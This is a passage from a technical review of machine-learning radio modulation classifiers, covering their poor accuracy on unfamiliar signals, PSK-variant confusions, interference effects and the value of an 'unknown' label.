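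Low accuracy on unfamiliar signals is also a weakness. The 23.2% accuracy was measured on ordinary transmissions that were not designed to deceive a classifier. If a receiver has the same problem, an opponent can evade it by using an unusual symbol rate or pulse shape. This takes no extra power and corrupts no bits as long as the intended recipient knows the settings. Rajagopal and colleagues point out that cheap software-defined radios have made such custom links easy to build. Their system is meant for signals with these unusual parameters, which standard decoders cannot handle.

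Wavecom's list of known errors gives examples from a commercial classifier. The classifier has difficulty with burst signals because they are present for only a small part of the sampling time. It may mistake a slow frequency-shift signal for fast Morse code. It can confuse two variants of PSK if its estimate of the centre frequency is wrong by a particular fraction of the symbol rate. For example, one variant of BPSK rotates its constellation by 90 degrees with each symbol, and a frequency error of a quarter of the symbol rate rotates ordinary BPSK by the same amount. The two signals are then identical, so no training could separate them without other information.

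De Vrieze and colleagues showed with office recordings that ordinary interference can do as much harm as a computed perturbation. Such interference will occur in a crowded band without any hostile intent, and an attacker who cannot compute a perturbation can create it deliberately.

Receivers that can label a signal "unknown" handle unfamiliar signals better than RadioML networks, which must assign every signal to one of their classes. If the classifier uses that label when it should, an analyst has to spend time on the signal, but the receiver does not give it a false label. Field updates like those Epiq Solutions describes can add the signal to the classifier's known classes within a day, but only after an operator has noticed it and labelled it correctly.
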